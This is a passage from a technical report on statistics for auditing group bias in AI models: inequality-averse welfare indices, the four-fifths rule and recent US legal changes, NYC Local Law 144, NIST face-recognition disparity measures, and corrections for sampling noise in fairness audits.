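At ε = 1 this becomes the geometric mean. For A it is the fourth root of 90 × 80 × 80 × 70, which is 79.7 per cent. The Atkinson index is the proportion of the average that we could give up in exchange for perfect equality without reducing welfare:

Atkinson index = 1 − yₑ ÷ ȳ

A's index is 1 − 79.7/80, or about 0.004. Someone with this degree of aversion to inequality would accept a drop in the average from 80 to 79.7 per cent to make the groups equal, but not a drop to 70.

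| Inequality aversion | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 70.0 |
| 1 | 79.7 | 79.4 | 14.6 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 14.1 | 70.0 |
| 10 | 77.0 | 74.8 | 11.6 | 70.0 |
| No limit | 70.0 | 70.0 | 10.0 | 70.0 |

The table gives the equivalent equal rates. As aversion increases, these rates fall towards the lowest group rate, so maximin is the limiting case. A ranks above D at every finite level of aversion. Even if D's rate were 71 per cent for every group, A would rank above it until aversion reached about 99, which shows how extreme maximin is.

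The equivalent rate includes the overall level, but the Atkinson index does not. The index is zero for D and positive for A, so an auditor who chooses models by the index alone will still level down. The Atkinson index ranks models in the same order as the generalised entropy index with α = 1 − ε.

An auditor can choose a value of ε by judging simple cases. Parfit compares a world where half the people are at 100 and half at 200 with one where everyone is at 140. The equivalent equal level of the unequal world is 141 at ε = 1 and 133 at ε = 2. Someone who thinks the unequal world is slightly better therefore has an aversion of about 1, and someone who thinks it is clearly worse needs a higher value. The same method works for real results. In the first set of scores from *One Model, Many Morals*, Qwen3.5-27B and Mistral-7B nearly tie at ε = 1, with equivalent scores of 0.646 and 0.644, although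 Qwen's average is much higher. At higher values of ε, Mistral ranks ahead because its performance is more even.

At ε = 1 or above, a single group with a rate of zero makes the equivalent rate zero. Rates of 100, 100, 100 and 0 then get the same score as rates of zero for every group. An auditor who expects zeros should use a value of ε below 1.

### How the scale changes the weights

*The Apparent Discrepancy Between Social Inequality in Disability-Free and Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy* (Skarda, Lomas and Cookson, 2026) found that high values of ε can make results depend heavily on how researchers score the outcome. The study combined a 2018 survey of 7,280 people in England with national mortality data to estimate lifetime health in five groups of neighbourhoods, from the most to the least deprived. With a continuous score for quality of life, lifetime health ranged from 66.4 to 77.6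 years. With a yes-or-no measure that counted only years in good health, it ranged from 51.4 to 70.0.

The weight on a benefit to the most deprived group, compared with the same benefit to the least deprived, is

weight = (rate of best-off group ÷ rate of worst-off group)^ε

At ε = 1, this is 1.17 for the continuous score and 1.36 for the yes-or-no measure. At ε = 10, the values are 4.79 and 21.69. An earlier study estimated the English public's aversion to health inequality at 10.95, so an ε of 10 is not an arbitrary extreme.

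The yes-or-no measure exaggerates the difference because it gives a year in less than good health the same value as being dead. Skarda and colleagues suggest replacing 0 and 1 with values closer to the average quality of life in each category. They also suggest further lowering the value for poor health to reflect its heavier burden in deprived areas.

Audits of language models often make the same simplification. Suppose a chatbot answers 90 per cent of one group's questions correctly and 60 per cent of another's, and an incomplete answer counts as a failure. The ratio is 1.5, so at ε = 10 a gain of one percentage point for the worse-off group counts 58 times as much as the same gain for the other group. If the incomplete answers are half as useful as correct ones, the groups' scores are 95 and 80, and the weight drops to 5.6. At ε = 1, the two weights are much closer together, at 1.5 and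 1.19. An auditor with yes-or-no data should therefore use a modest value of ε, or check whether a failure is worth nothing to the user. A value of ε estimated from people's views about lifespans also can't simply be applied to approval rates. For C, whose best rate is twice its worst, ε = 10 would give a weight of 1,024.

The welfare function also has to use group rates. When computed from individual yes-or-no outcomes, total welfare depends only on the average, as total inequality does, so it gives no extra weight to worse-off groups.

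### Sen's index and the axioms of welfare

The economist Amartya Sen proposed a simpler way to combine the average with inequality:

welfare = ȳ × (1 − Gini)

A's average is 80 and its Gini coefficient is 0.047, so its welfare is 76.3, compared with 70 for D. With four groups, the formula gives the rates weights of 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, from lowest to highest. The index is also the average of the lower rate when we draw two groups at random with replacement.

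Every weight is positive, so raising any group's rate raises the index. Other combinations that look just as reasonable lack this property. Multiplying the average by the impact ratio gives 62 for A and 70 for D, and subtracting the gap from the average gives 60 and 70. Both scores include the overall level, but both would lead a developer to level down. With four groups, an auditor who subtracts a multiple of the gap needs to keep that multiple below a quarter for the score to rise when only the best-off group improves.

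*An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) makes this property an axiom and adds several others. The order of the groups must not matter, and small changes in the rates must not cause jumps in welfare. Multiplying every rate by a number must multiply welfare by the same number, and welfare must be 1 if every rate is 1. Groups that do equally well under two models must not affect which model is better. Cousins proves that Atkinson's equivalent equal rate is the only family of formulas that satisfies all of these axioms. The transfer principle then rules out negative values of ε.

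Sen's index fails the axiom about unaffected groups, because which of two models scores higher can depend on a group for which both have the same rate. Suppose one model has rates of 50 and 90 per cent for two groups, another has 60 and 70, and both have the same rate for a third. If that shared rate is 40 per cent, the second model scores higher, with an index of 50.0 against 48.9. If it is 95 per cent, the first model scores higher, with 68.3 against 67.2.

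Whether this is a flaw depends on why the worse off matter. A third group's rate should be irrelevant on the priority view, where a group's claim depends on its own level, but it can be relevant for an egalitarian, who bases the claim on how the group compares with others. Temkin (2003) concludes that priority is no substitute for equality, and the two formulas reflect the difference between them. An auditor who cares about unequal treatment has a reason to prefer Sen's index, even though it fails the axiom.

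Cousins also shows that calculating welfare from successes and calculating harm from errors can rank models differently. The measure of harm, which Cousins calls "malfare", gives extra weight to the groups with the most errors. Suppose one model has success rates of 90 and 50 per cent for two groups, and another has 66 per cent for both. The geometric mean of the success rates is higher for the first model, at 67.1 against 66. But the square root of the average squared error rate is 36.1 for the first model and 34 for the second, so the second is better on this measure of harm. In general, no choice of parameters makes the two approaches agree, except when only the average or only the worst-off group counts.

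The choice between success rates and error rates matters most for very good models. If two groups have success rates of 99 and 98 per cent, a gain of one percentage point counts almost equally for either group when ε = 1. Their error rates are 1 and 2 per cent, so if errors are squared, a small improvement counts twice as much for the group with more errors. Current models make few mistakes on many tasks, so an auditor who wants to give substantial priority to the worse-served group should use error rates.

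In an experiment on the Adult data, Cousins trained classifiers to minimise harm and gradually increased the weight on the worst-served groups. White people made up 85 per cent of the data, and with no extra weight, the classifier served small, traditionally marginalised groups poorly. As the weight increased, most of the early improvement went to Black people, about 10 per cent of the data. At higher weights, results for Native Americans, about 1 per cent, improved sharply, while errors for White and Asian people generally rose. The gains for the smallest groups were overstated because the classifier fitted the training examples much better than new ones.

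### Whether a welfare index still measures bias

Sen's index gives a better score to A, which treats groups differently, than to D, which treats them all alike. That ranking is reasonable for someone choosing a model to use, but it would be misleading to publish it as a finding that A is less biased.

The index usually depends mostly on the average. A scores 6.3 points more than D because its average is 10 points higher, and it loses only 3.8 of those points to inequality. C loses even less to inequality, 1.9 points, but scores far lower because its average is 15 per cent. When models differ much more in quality than in how evenly they treat groups, ranking them by welfare will give nearly the same order as ranking them by average quality. An auditor can avoid confusion by publishing the average and the loss from inequality separately. For Sen's index, that loss is the absolute Gini, an ordinary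 measure of dispersion.

A company that called a welfare index a bias score could improve its score by improving results only for the group it already served best. If A's highest rate rose from 90 to 100 per cent and the other three rates stayed the same, Sen's index would rise from 76.3 to 76.9, even though the gap between the best- and worst-served groups would widen from 20 points to 30.

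## Checking which statistic laws and standards require

Some auditors cannot choose their formula because a law or an official test already specifies it. US employment law uses the impact ratio, which is calculated from selection rates. Face recognition testers use ratios of error rates, and they have compared several formulas before settling on any.

### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 four US agencies jointly adopted the *Uniform guidelines on employee selection procedures* of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work. The Guidelines contain a test for spotting hiring procedures that deserve a closer look, in which an employer divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. Federal enforcement agencies will generally regard a result below four-fifths, or 80 per cent, as evidence of adverse impact (Code of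 Federal Regulations, 2010).

Model A falls just below the 0.8 threshold with a ratio of 0.78, though its two middle groups pass at 0.89. Model B has two groups below the threshold. Under model C, every group except the best-treated one fails, with ratios of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.50. Model D passes. The rule allows a larger gap when the highest rate is higher. The gap can be 18 percentage points when the best-treated group's rate is 90 per cent, but only 4 points when it is 20 per cent.

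A ratio of 0.78 does not establish that model A is illegal. The Guidelines allow exceptions. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if there were few applicants. The ratio is also relevant to only one part of a legal claim. Under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a rejected applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, meaning that it falls more heavily on one group even if nobody intended it to. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. Title VII does not name a statistic for any of these steps.

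Computer scientists have nevertheless adopted the rule as a general test of fairness. Raghavan and Kim write that many efforts to make models fair refer to it as a measure of compliance with discrimination law. The rule is attractive because it reduces a hard question to one division. If a tool selects 67 per cent of Black applicants and 90 per cent of White applicants, the ratio is 0.74 and the tool fails.

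The Fairlearn documentation calls this use of the rule wrong in many scenarios. The threshold comes from US federal employment law and has no validity outside it, so an auditor can't apply it to medical triage or chatbot answers. Even in employment, a developer whose model scores 0.81 may wrongly feel safe from a lawsuit. Fairlearn also objects to treating fairness and legality as the same thing, and recommends starting from the harms people could suffer and working back to the model.

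Another reason not to apply the 80 per cent line to matched sets is that the copies in a set differ only in the name. The rule concerns real applicants, who differ in experience and qualifications, so some difference in selection rates may have an innocent cause. If a model advances the copies with Black women's names 85 per cent as often as the others, it passes the four-fifths test while rejecting people it would have accepted under another name. That looks more like direct discrimination than like a neutral test with uneven results, so a tolerance of 20 per cent makes little sense. An auditor can still report the impact ratio for a matched set, but should judge it against 1 and the noise floor.

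### Federal policy since April 2025

The rule has lost much of its official standing. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact law. The EEOC later moved to close every pending charge that alleged only disparate impact, as Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact* (2025) reports. The agency also took down a May 2023 document that had encouraged employers to check AI tools for adverse impact, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

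The Justice Department went further in June 2026, when its Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. It mainly argues that employers who fear a claim based on statistics will make decisions by race to keep the numbers even. It cites New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a fire department promotion exam after White firefighters did better than others. In 2009 the Supreme Court held that throwing out the results was itself discrimination.

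The opinion would limit disparate-impact liability to practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. It treats aptitude tests and similar selection procedures as job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary, and requires the applicant to prove that the challenged practice caused the disparity. Statistics could still be one piece of evidence of intent. On this reading, a ratio of 0.78 or even 0.50 would prove very little by itself.

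The agencies have been withdrawing the Guidelines one by one. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which regulates federal hiring, removed them from its rules, effective 31 July according to the law firm NT Lakis. The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations*, which covers its copy of the Guidelines, took effect on 26 October 2026. The EEOC's copy matters most to private employers. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the agency had sent its proposed rescission to the White House for review. The EEOC's published agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027. Agencies often miss such dates, so an employer should check whether the EEOC has issued the rule before citing the Guidelines as current.

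None of this changes the statute. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII, and that it is unclear how far courts will keep relying on the Guidelines' methods. Former leaders of the agencies dispute the Justice Department's reasoning. According to a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, they object that it relies heavily on an opinion by Justice Scalia in the New Haven case that no other justice joined. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the basic legal question about any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. A disparity statistic can't show that, whichever formula an auditor uses.

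If the EEOC completes its withdrawal, Title VII will still require plaintiffs to show a disparate impact, but no federal employment guideline will define disparate impact by the four-fifths ratio. Lawyers would have more freedom to choose between ratios, differences and significance tests, and more reason to argue over the choice.

The four-fifths rule in the Guidelines compares every race, sex or ethnic group with whichever group has the highest rate, so it satisfies the anonymity axiom. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel supports this feature by holding that disparate-impact law covers majority and minority groups alike. It rejects the view of some legal scholars, and of the US Commission on Civil Rights in 1981, that the law should not protect White men. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla and colleagues follow the Guidelines in their four-fifths test by dividing by the highest group's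 rate, although they use White men as the reference group elsewhere. The surviving hiring effects in that paper put White men's names last, so keeping White men as the reference for the test would give ratios above 1 and miss the disparity.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 is more specific than any federal rule. It bars employers in the city from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

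The city's rules also specify the impact ratio. The auditor calculates it first for sex, then for race and ethnicity, and then for combinations of the two. Checking combinations can reveal a disparity that separate checks by race and by sex miss, as in one arrangement of model B. The auditor may leave out a category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, but must still report its size and its rate.

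Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.50 for model C and keep using the model without breaking that law, though the figure might help a rejected applicant who sued under another law. The audit normally uses data from the tool's real use, but it may use test data if there is too little real-use data. The published ratio may therefore differ from the one a matched set gives for the same tool.

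Many hiring tools give scores instead of decisions. The city's first draft rules would have divided one category's average score by another's. That ratio depends on where the scale starts, as the sentiment scores of models E and F showed. The final rules replace the average with a "scoring rate", the share of a category that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor calculates the impact ratio from the scoring rates.

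A scoring rate has a true zero, and adding 50 to every score leaves it unchanged. Another advantage is that, if there are no tied scores, about half of the sample is above the median whatever tool the auditor tests, so the overall scoring rate can't differ much between tools. If the sample also has two categories of equal size, the ratio is the same whether the auditor counts people above the median or below it. If 60 per cent of one category and 40 per cent of the other score above the median, the ratio is 0.67 either way.

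However, the employer may not use the median to make its decision. If half of each category scores above the median, the ratio is 1, even if everyone in the top tenth belongs to one category. An employer that interviews only the top tenth would then interview no one from the other category. Conversely, if all the scores lie between 79 and 81, a difference of less than one point between the categories' average scores can give a ratio far below 0.8, even if the employer would interview everyone who scores above 70.

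Tied scores are particularly likely with language models, which often give round numbers. If a model gives 70 per cent of candidates exactly 85 and another 10 per cent a higher score, the median is 85 and only that 10 per cent counts as above it, so the ratio describes a small minority of candidates. An auditor who has to publish the official ratio can avoid misleading readers by also publishing the ratio at the employer's cut-off.

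### State laws and the EU AI Act

Some other laws on algorithmic bias don't specify a statistic. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, whose start date the legislature later postponed, defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of a protected characteristic. This definition leaves open how large a difference counts as an impact and whether to measure it in points or as a ratio. An amendment to Illinois's Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, covers employers' use of AI that has the effect of discriminating, but it doesn't name a statistic either.

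California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, make evidence of anti-bias testing relevant when an employer defends itself against a claim. The employer chooses the statistic, but has a reason to choose a defensible one because the quality and scope of the testing count. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact is not enough by itself to show intent. A disparity statistic therefore matters much less in a Texas case than in one under the Illinois law.

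The EU AI Act also does not specify a formula. Providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could affect fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

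The technical documentation for a high-risk system must include the metrics the provider used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts, but two providers could choose different statistics and both comply. A regulator comparing a gap from one company with a Gini coefficient from another would learn little about which system is more biased. The regulator could compare the systems using the underlying group rates if both companies had measured the same outcome for the same groups.

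### Ratios of error rates in face recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested face recognition algorithms for many years and has had to rank them by group disparities. An algorithm can make a false match, by accepting photos of two different people as the same person, or a false non-match, by failing to link two photos of one person. If the algorithm is used to unlock a phone, a false match lets in an impostor and a false non-match locks out the owner. NIST keeps the two errors separate because their relative importance depends on the application.

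In 2022 NIST published a draft report on how to summarise demographic differences in these errors. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* recounts that NIST compared several measures and found none perfectly suited to the task. Its leading candidate was the highest group's error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates:

worst ÷ geometric mean = max eₖ ÷ (e₁ × e₂ × … × e_K)^(1/K)

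Here eₖ is the error rate of group k, and a result of 1 means parity. Dividing by the lowest rate would be simpler, but with dozens of groups the lowest rate may be close to zero by chance, making the ratio huge. The geometric mean uses every group's rate, so one very low rate has less influence. But if any group's rate is zero, the geometric mean is also zero.

NIST's results page, *FRTE Demographics*, still calls its summary measures drafts and reports several side by side. The table shows these measures calculated from the failure rates of models A, B and C.

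| NIST's measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst rate ÷ best rate | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.13 |
| Worst rate ÷ arithmetic mean | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.06 |
| Worst rate ÷ geometric mean | 1.61 | 1.73 | 1.06 |
| Average distance from the geometric mean, in powers of ten | 0.135 | 0.239 | 0.013 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.044 |

The Gini coefficients are twice those given earlier for failures because NIST's definition divides the mean absolute difference by the mean, not by twice the mean as is usual. This does not affect the ranking, but an auditor should check which definition was used before comparing NIST's figures with other Gini coefficients.

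Unlike the first two measures, NIST's leading candidate satisfies the strict transfer principle. It falls whenever errors move from a worse-served group to a better-served one without reversing the groups' order. Such a transfer brings the two groups' error rates closer together, which raises their product and therefore the geometric mean, while the highest rate can't go up. The measure also ranks B as less equal than A.

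The average distance from the geometric mean looks similar, but it fails even the weak transfer principle because it can rise when a disparity shrinks. Suppose four groups have error rates of 1, 1, 4 and 8 per cent, and a change to the algorithm lowers the last group's rate by two percentage points and raises the third's by two, leaving both at 6 per cent. The measure rises from 0.376 to 0.389, although the worst-served group is better off and two groups have become equal.

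Ratios of error rates suit face recognition because the errors are so rare. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000. If one group's rate were 1 in 100,000 and another's were 300 in 100,000, the second would be 300 times the first, but the gap would be only 0.3 percentage points and the ratio between their correct rejection rates would be 0.997. Either of those last two figures would suggest near-perfect equality to a reader used to the four-fifths rule. Setting thresholds this way also removes much of the difficulty of comparing algorithms with different average error rates, a difficulty that language model auditors usually can't avoid.

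The overall rate of false non-matches is not fixed in this way, so a ratio can again favour an algorithm that is worse for every group. Suppose one algorithm fails for 0.01 per cent of one group and 0.1 per cent of another, and a second fails for 2 and 3 per cent. The worst rate divided by the geometric mean is 3.2 for the first and 1.2 for the second, yet the first fails far less often for both groups. Biometric Update lists this among the problems NIST's draft examined. NIST's tables put a summary false non-match rate before the disparity measures so that readers can look at the more accurate algorithms first.

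The 2022 scores depended heavily on the kind of error. Almost every algorithm scored between 1 and 2 for false non-matches, while scores for false matches ranged from slightly over 6 to more than 300. Corsight AI announced that its algorithm had an equal false match rate for Black and White test groups, among both men and women, but its false match score across all groups was 20.63. Both results can be true because the announcement compared only a few of the groups that NIST tests.

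NIST's current tables for false matches cover 50 groups, formed from five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. Besides summary measures, they give ratios between particular groups, such as East Africa to Eastern Europe and women to men. For the regional ratio, NIST takes geometric means over the same ten combinations of age and sex in each region, so a difference in the age or sex of the people tested can't produce the disparity. The ratios also show which group does worse. NIST also cautions that the photograph may cause a false non-match, because poor lighting can under-expose dark-skinned faces. Reducing a disparity in false non-matches may therefore require better cameras as much as a better algorithm.

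The international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10, published in 2024, extends this work beyond NIST's own tests. It sets requirements for estimating and reporting how a biometric system's performance varies across demographic groups.

### What the legal ratio commits an auditor to

The impact ratio is scale-invariant, so the US rules treat selection rates of 9 and 7 per cent like rates of 90 and 70. This is reasonable for hiring, because employers usually have few places to fill, and a group whose members are a fifth less likely to get one has the same complaint whether the employer interviews many people or few. It is harder to defend for services that a company could provide to everyone.

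Both the Guidelines and Local Law 144 call for a ratio for each group, so a reader of a full audit can tell model A from model B. News reports and sales material are likely to quote only the lowest ratio, which doesn't distinguish the two models because it doesn't depend on the groups in the middle.

The rules also compare selection rates rather than rejection rates, which matters a lot when selection rates are high. If every group has a selection rate of at least 80 per cent, no group can fall below four-fifths of the highest rate, however much their rejection rates differ. Suppose an auditor applies the rule to a triage model that sends 99 per cent of one group's urgent cases to a doctor and 80 per cent of another's. The ratio is 0.81, above the four-fifths threshold, although the model misses the second group's urgent cases 20 times as often as the first's.

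## Estimating a disparity from noisy model outputs

The comparisons so far treated every group rate as exact. In practice, auditors estimate each rate from a limited number of outputs, and the estimates differ by chance even if the model treats every group alike. Most disparity statistics can't go below zero, so these chance differences push them up.

Suppose a model gives a favourable output 80 per cent of the time for each of six groups, and an auditor collects n outputs per group. The typical error in a group's estimated rate is its standard error:

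standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With 100 outputs per group, the standard error of each group's estimated rate is 4 percentage points. If the errors are roughly normal, the highest of six estimates exceeds the lowest by 2.534 standard errors on average, so a model with no disparity would show an average gap of about 10 points. With 20 outputs per group, the standard error is 8.9 points and the expected gap is about 23.

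| Statistic | True value | Expected with 100 outputs per group | Expected with 20 outputs per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (points) | 0 | 10 | 23 |
| Standard deviation (points) | 0 | 3.5 | 7.8 |
| Mean absolute deviation (points) | 0 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.024 | 0.053 |
| Impact ratio | 1 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Lowest rate (%) | 80 | 75 | 69 |

With 20 outputs per group, this perfectly equal model looks slightly more unequal than model A, which has a true gap of 20 points and a true Gini coefficient of 0.047. The equal model's expected impact ratio is below four-fifths.

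### Subtracting noise from the variance

Lum and colleagues call this problem statistical bias, meaning that an estimate is wrong on average. They proved that it affects the variance, the mean absolute deviation and the largest absolute deviation. For the gap, the ratio and the generalised entropy index, they used simulations that divided 5,000 people into 5 to 150 groups. Every statistic overstated the disparity, and the error grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous. An audit by language, with 40 groups, would therefore tend to show more disparity than an audit of the same people by age, with 15 groups, even if the true disparities were equal.

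The variance is the one statistic for which they could work out the size of the error. If σₖ is the standard error of group k's rate, and the variance formula divides by K − 1, then

expected observed variance = true variance + (1/K) Σ σₖ²

The variance of the group rates, computed by dividing by one less than the number of groups, is half the average squared difference between the rates of two different groups. Independent errors in two rates add σⱼ² + σₖ² to their expected squared difference, whatever the true difference is. After halving and averaging over all pairs, the errors add the average of the σₖ² to the expected variance.

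To correct the observed variance, we estimate each group's sampling variance as yₖ(1 − yₖ)/nₖ and subtract the average of these estimates. With 20 outputs per group, model A's four sampling variances are 45, 80, 80 and 105 squared points, which average 77.5. Its true variance is 66.7, so its observed variance would average 144. Model D's groups have identical rates, but its observed variance would average 105. Subtracting the sampling variance brings the two averages to about 67 and 0. An auditor who prefers the version of the variance that divides by K can then multiply the result by (K − 1)/K.

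Lum and colleagues trace the formula to a 1954 paper by the statistician William Cochran on combining experiments. The corrected variance can be negative, and they follow the usual practice of reporting zero instead, which brings back some of the upward bias. For six equal groups with 100 outputs each, the reported values would average about 4 squared points, compared with 16 for the uncorrected variance. An auditor who combines many tasks should therefore average the corrected values first and replace a negative result with zero only at the end. The estimate also fails for a group with 20 favourable outputs out of 20, because the formula gives that group a sampling variance of zero.

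### Why an ordinary bootstrap fails

An auditor also needs an interval showing how uncertain the estimate is. The usual method is the bootstrap. The auditor draws n outputs at random with replacement from each group's original n, so some can appear more than once and others not at all, then recalculates the groups' rates and the disparity between them. The auditor repeats this hundreds of times, and the middle 95 per cent of the resulting disparities forms the interval.

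For the variance across groups, this interval is in the wrong place. With six equal groups and 100 outputs each, the observed rates already have a sampling variance of 16 squared points. Resampling adds almost 16 more, so the bootstrap variances average about 32 when the true variance is zero. Applying the correction for sampling error once still leaves 16. The "double-corrected" estimator of Lum and colleagues removes both layers of noise:

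1. Resample the outputs within each group and calculate the new group rates, yₖ*.
2. Calculate the variance of these rates, dividing by K − 1.
3. For each group, estimate the noise from both layers as 2yₖ*(1 − yₖ*)/nₖ − yₖ*(1 − yₖ*)/nₖ².
4. Subtract the average of these estimates from the variance.
5. Repeat the process many times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

Lum and colleagues tested the method on simulated audits of 5,000 people in 100 groups. The groups had either 50 members each or between 10 and 90. Their true rates were either all 80 per cent or spread evenly from 10 to 90 per cent. The table gives the percentage of simulated audits in which the 95 per cent interval contained the true variance.

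| Group sizes | True rates | No correction | One correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0 | 0 | 99.7 |
| Unequal | Equal | 0 | 0 | 99.3 |
| Equal | Unequal | 15.4 | 67.6 | 94.9 |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4 | 60.4 | 93.0 |

A hundred small groups is a severe test, and the ordinary bootstrap would do better with four large ones, but small groups are common in real data. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on the Adult census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, and examined its true positive rate, the share of high earners it correctly identified. Some groups were very small. The oldest age band made up only 0.1 per cent of the test data. The uncorrected intervals for both race and age excluded zero, so the classifier seemed clearly unequal. Both intervals included zero after the double correction, so these data could not establish that the classifier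 was unequal, though it may have been.

### Noise in a matched set

The formula p(1 − p)/n assumes that each group's outputs come from different, independently chosen cases. In a matched set, every group has the same cases, so a batch of weak applications lowers all the group rates together. Only the model's inconsistency on each case can make the rates differ by chance.

Suppose a model always approves 70 of 100 applications, never approves 10, and approves the other 20 half the time. Its expected approval rate is 80 per cent, and only those 20 applications add noise to the comparison between groups. The standard error of each group's rate is therefore 2.2 points, compared with 4 under the usual binomial formula. Across six identical groups, the expected gap between the highest and lowest rates is 5.7 points instead of 10. Subtracting the binomial variance would remove too much and could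 hide a real disparity.

The auditor can measure the value that should replace p(1 − p) in the formula by running each prompt more than once. The value is half the rate at which two runs on the same case disagree. For this model, two runs would disagree 10 per cent of the time, so the value is 0.05.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured this kind of disagreement in medical decisions. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the same sixteen invented patients ten times each, and its yes-or-no decisions differed in 8.7 per cent of the comparisons between runs. The rate was 2.2 per cent for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9 per cent for advising caution with controlled drugs, for which the prompt gave no criteria. Most of the disagreement came from a few cases, and 75 of the 96 combinations of patient and decision had the same answer all ten times. Across six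 models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 per cent.

Setting a model's temperature to zero, so that it picks the most probable next word, does not reliably make its outputs consistent. Three of four models on the researchers' own computer became fully consistent, but one reached through a commercial service still gave different outputs in 2.3 per cent of comparisons.

Many audits count how often a decision changes when only the group changes, which they call the flip rate. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that

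expected flip rate = average disagreement between identical runs + (change in probability)²

If changing a name raises the probability of approval from 50 to 60 per cent, two runs of the same prompt will disagree 50 per cent of the time with the first name and 48 per cent with the second. Two runs with different names will disagree 50 per cent of the time, so the flip rate is only one point above the average noise. A flip rate close to the noise level is therefore poor evidence of fairness. Comparing the approval rates directly would show the 10-point difference.

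Veldanda's study of explanations illustrates the opposite error. It tested whether absolute differences between paired explanations were greater than zero, and all eight measures were significant with p-values below 10⁻⁶². But any two answers with different wording have some absolute difference, so this result does not show that the group mattered. Only 4 of the 25 signed differences it reported were significant at the 5 per cent level, and chance alone would produce about one. A better baseline would have been the difference between explanations for two names from the same group.

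### Comparing six groups with two runs

An auditor who measures the noise can still misjudge a disparity by comparing the noise with the wrong statistic. Morla and colleagues found this error in their first draft of *AgentFairBench*. They had divided the average range of scores across six names by the average difference between two runs of the same prompt and got about 2.4, which they took for a substantial disparity.

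Six scores usually spread further than two, even if all of them come from the same distribution. Let F(x) be the probability that one score is no higher than x. The point x lies within the range of k scores unless all k are below it or all k are above it, which gives a probability of 1 − F(x)^k − (1 − F(x))^k. Adding this up over the whole scale gives the expected length of the range:

expected range of k scores = ∫ [1 − F(x)^k − (1 − F(x))^k] dx

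For normally distributed scores, the expected range is 1.128 standard deviations for two scores and 2.534 for six. The second is 2.25 times the first, so nearly all of the apparent disparity in the first draft came from comparing the range of six scores with the range of two.

The same thing happens with yes-or-no decisions. If a model approves 10 per cent of applications at random, two runs disagree 18 per cent of the time, but six decisions include at least one disagreement 47 per cent of the time, 2.6 times as often.

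The final version of the audit has 7,909 decisions from four models: Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet, Claude Fable and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. Hiring has 24 matched sets, and lending and medical triage have 12 each. The researchers varied the instructions as well as the names. Four versions of the instructions asked the model to decide directly, reason first, imagine a panel discussion, or say whether it wanted more information. A fifth was as long as the instruction to reason but did not ask for reasoning. Haiku and Llama did all three tasks under all five versions, while the reported results for Sonnet and Fable cover only hiring under two versions, for a total of 34 combinations of model, task and instruction.

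Morla and colleagues estimated a noise floor, the range expected among six scores if names had no effect. They repeated each prompt two or three times and recorded how far each score fell from that prompt's average. For each profile, they drew six of these deviations at random, scaled them to the profile's usual noise, and calculated the range. They then averaged the ranges over many draws and all the profiles to get the floor. If the ratio of the observed range to the floor is 1, the observed disparity is the size that noise alone would produce on average.

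This correction changed most of the verdicts. Of 40 results with a usable ratio, including some that the final 34 combinations replaced, 32 were above the noise in the mismatched comparison and 10 in the matched one. Several of those 10 came from Llama, which often gave identical scores on repeated runs, so its noise floor was close to zero. Dividing by it produced ratios as high as 17.

### Shuffling the labels

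Morla and colleagues also used a permutation test, which needs no noise floor. If names have no effect, the six scores for a profile could have belonged to the six groups in any order. The researchers therefore shuffled the group labels within each matched set 10,000 times and recalculated a statistic each time. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a statistic at least as large as the observed one) ÷ (1 + number of shuffles)

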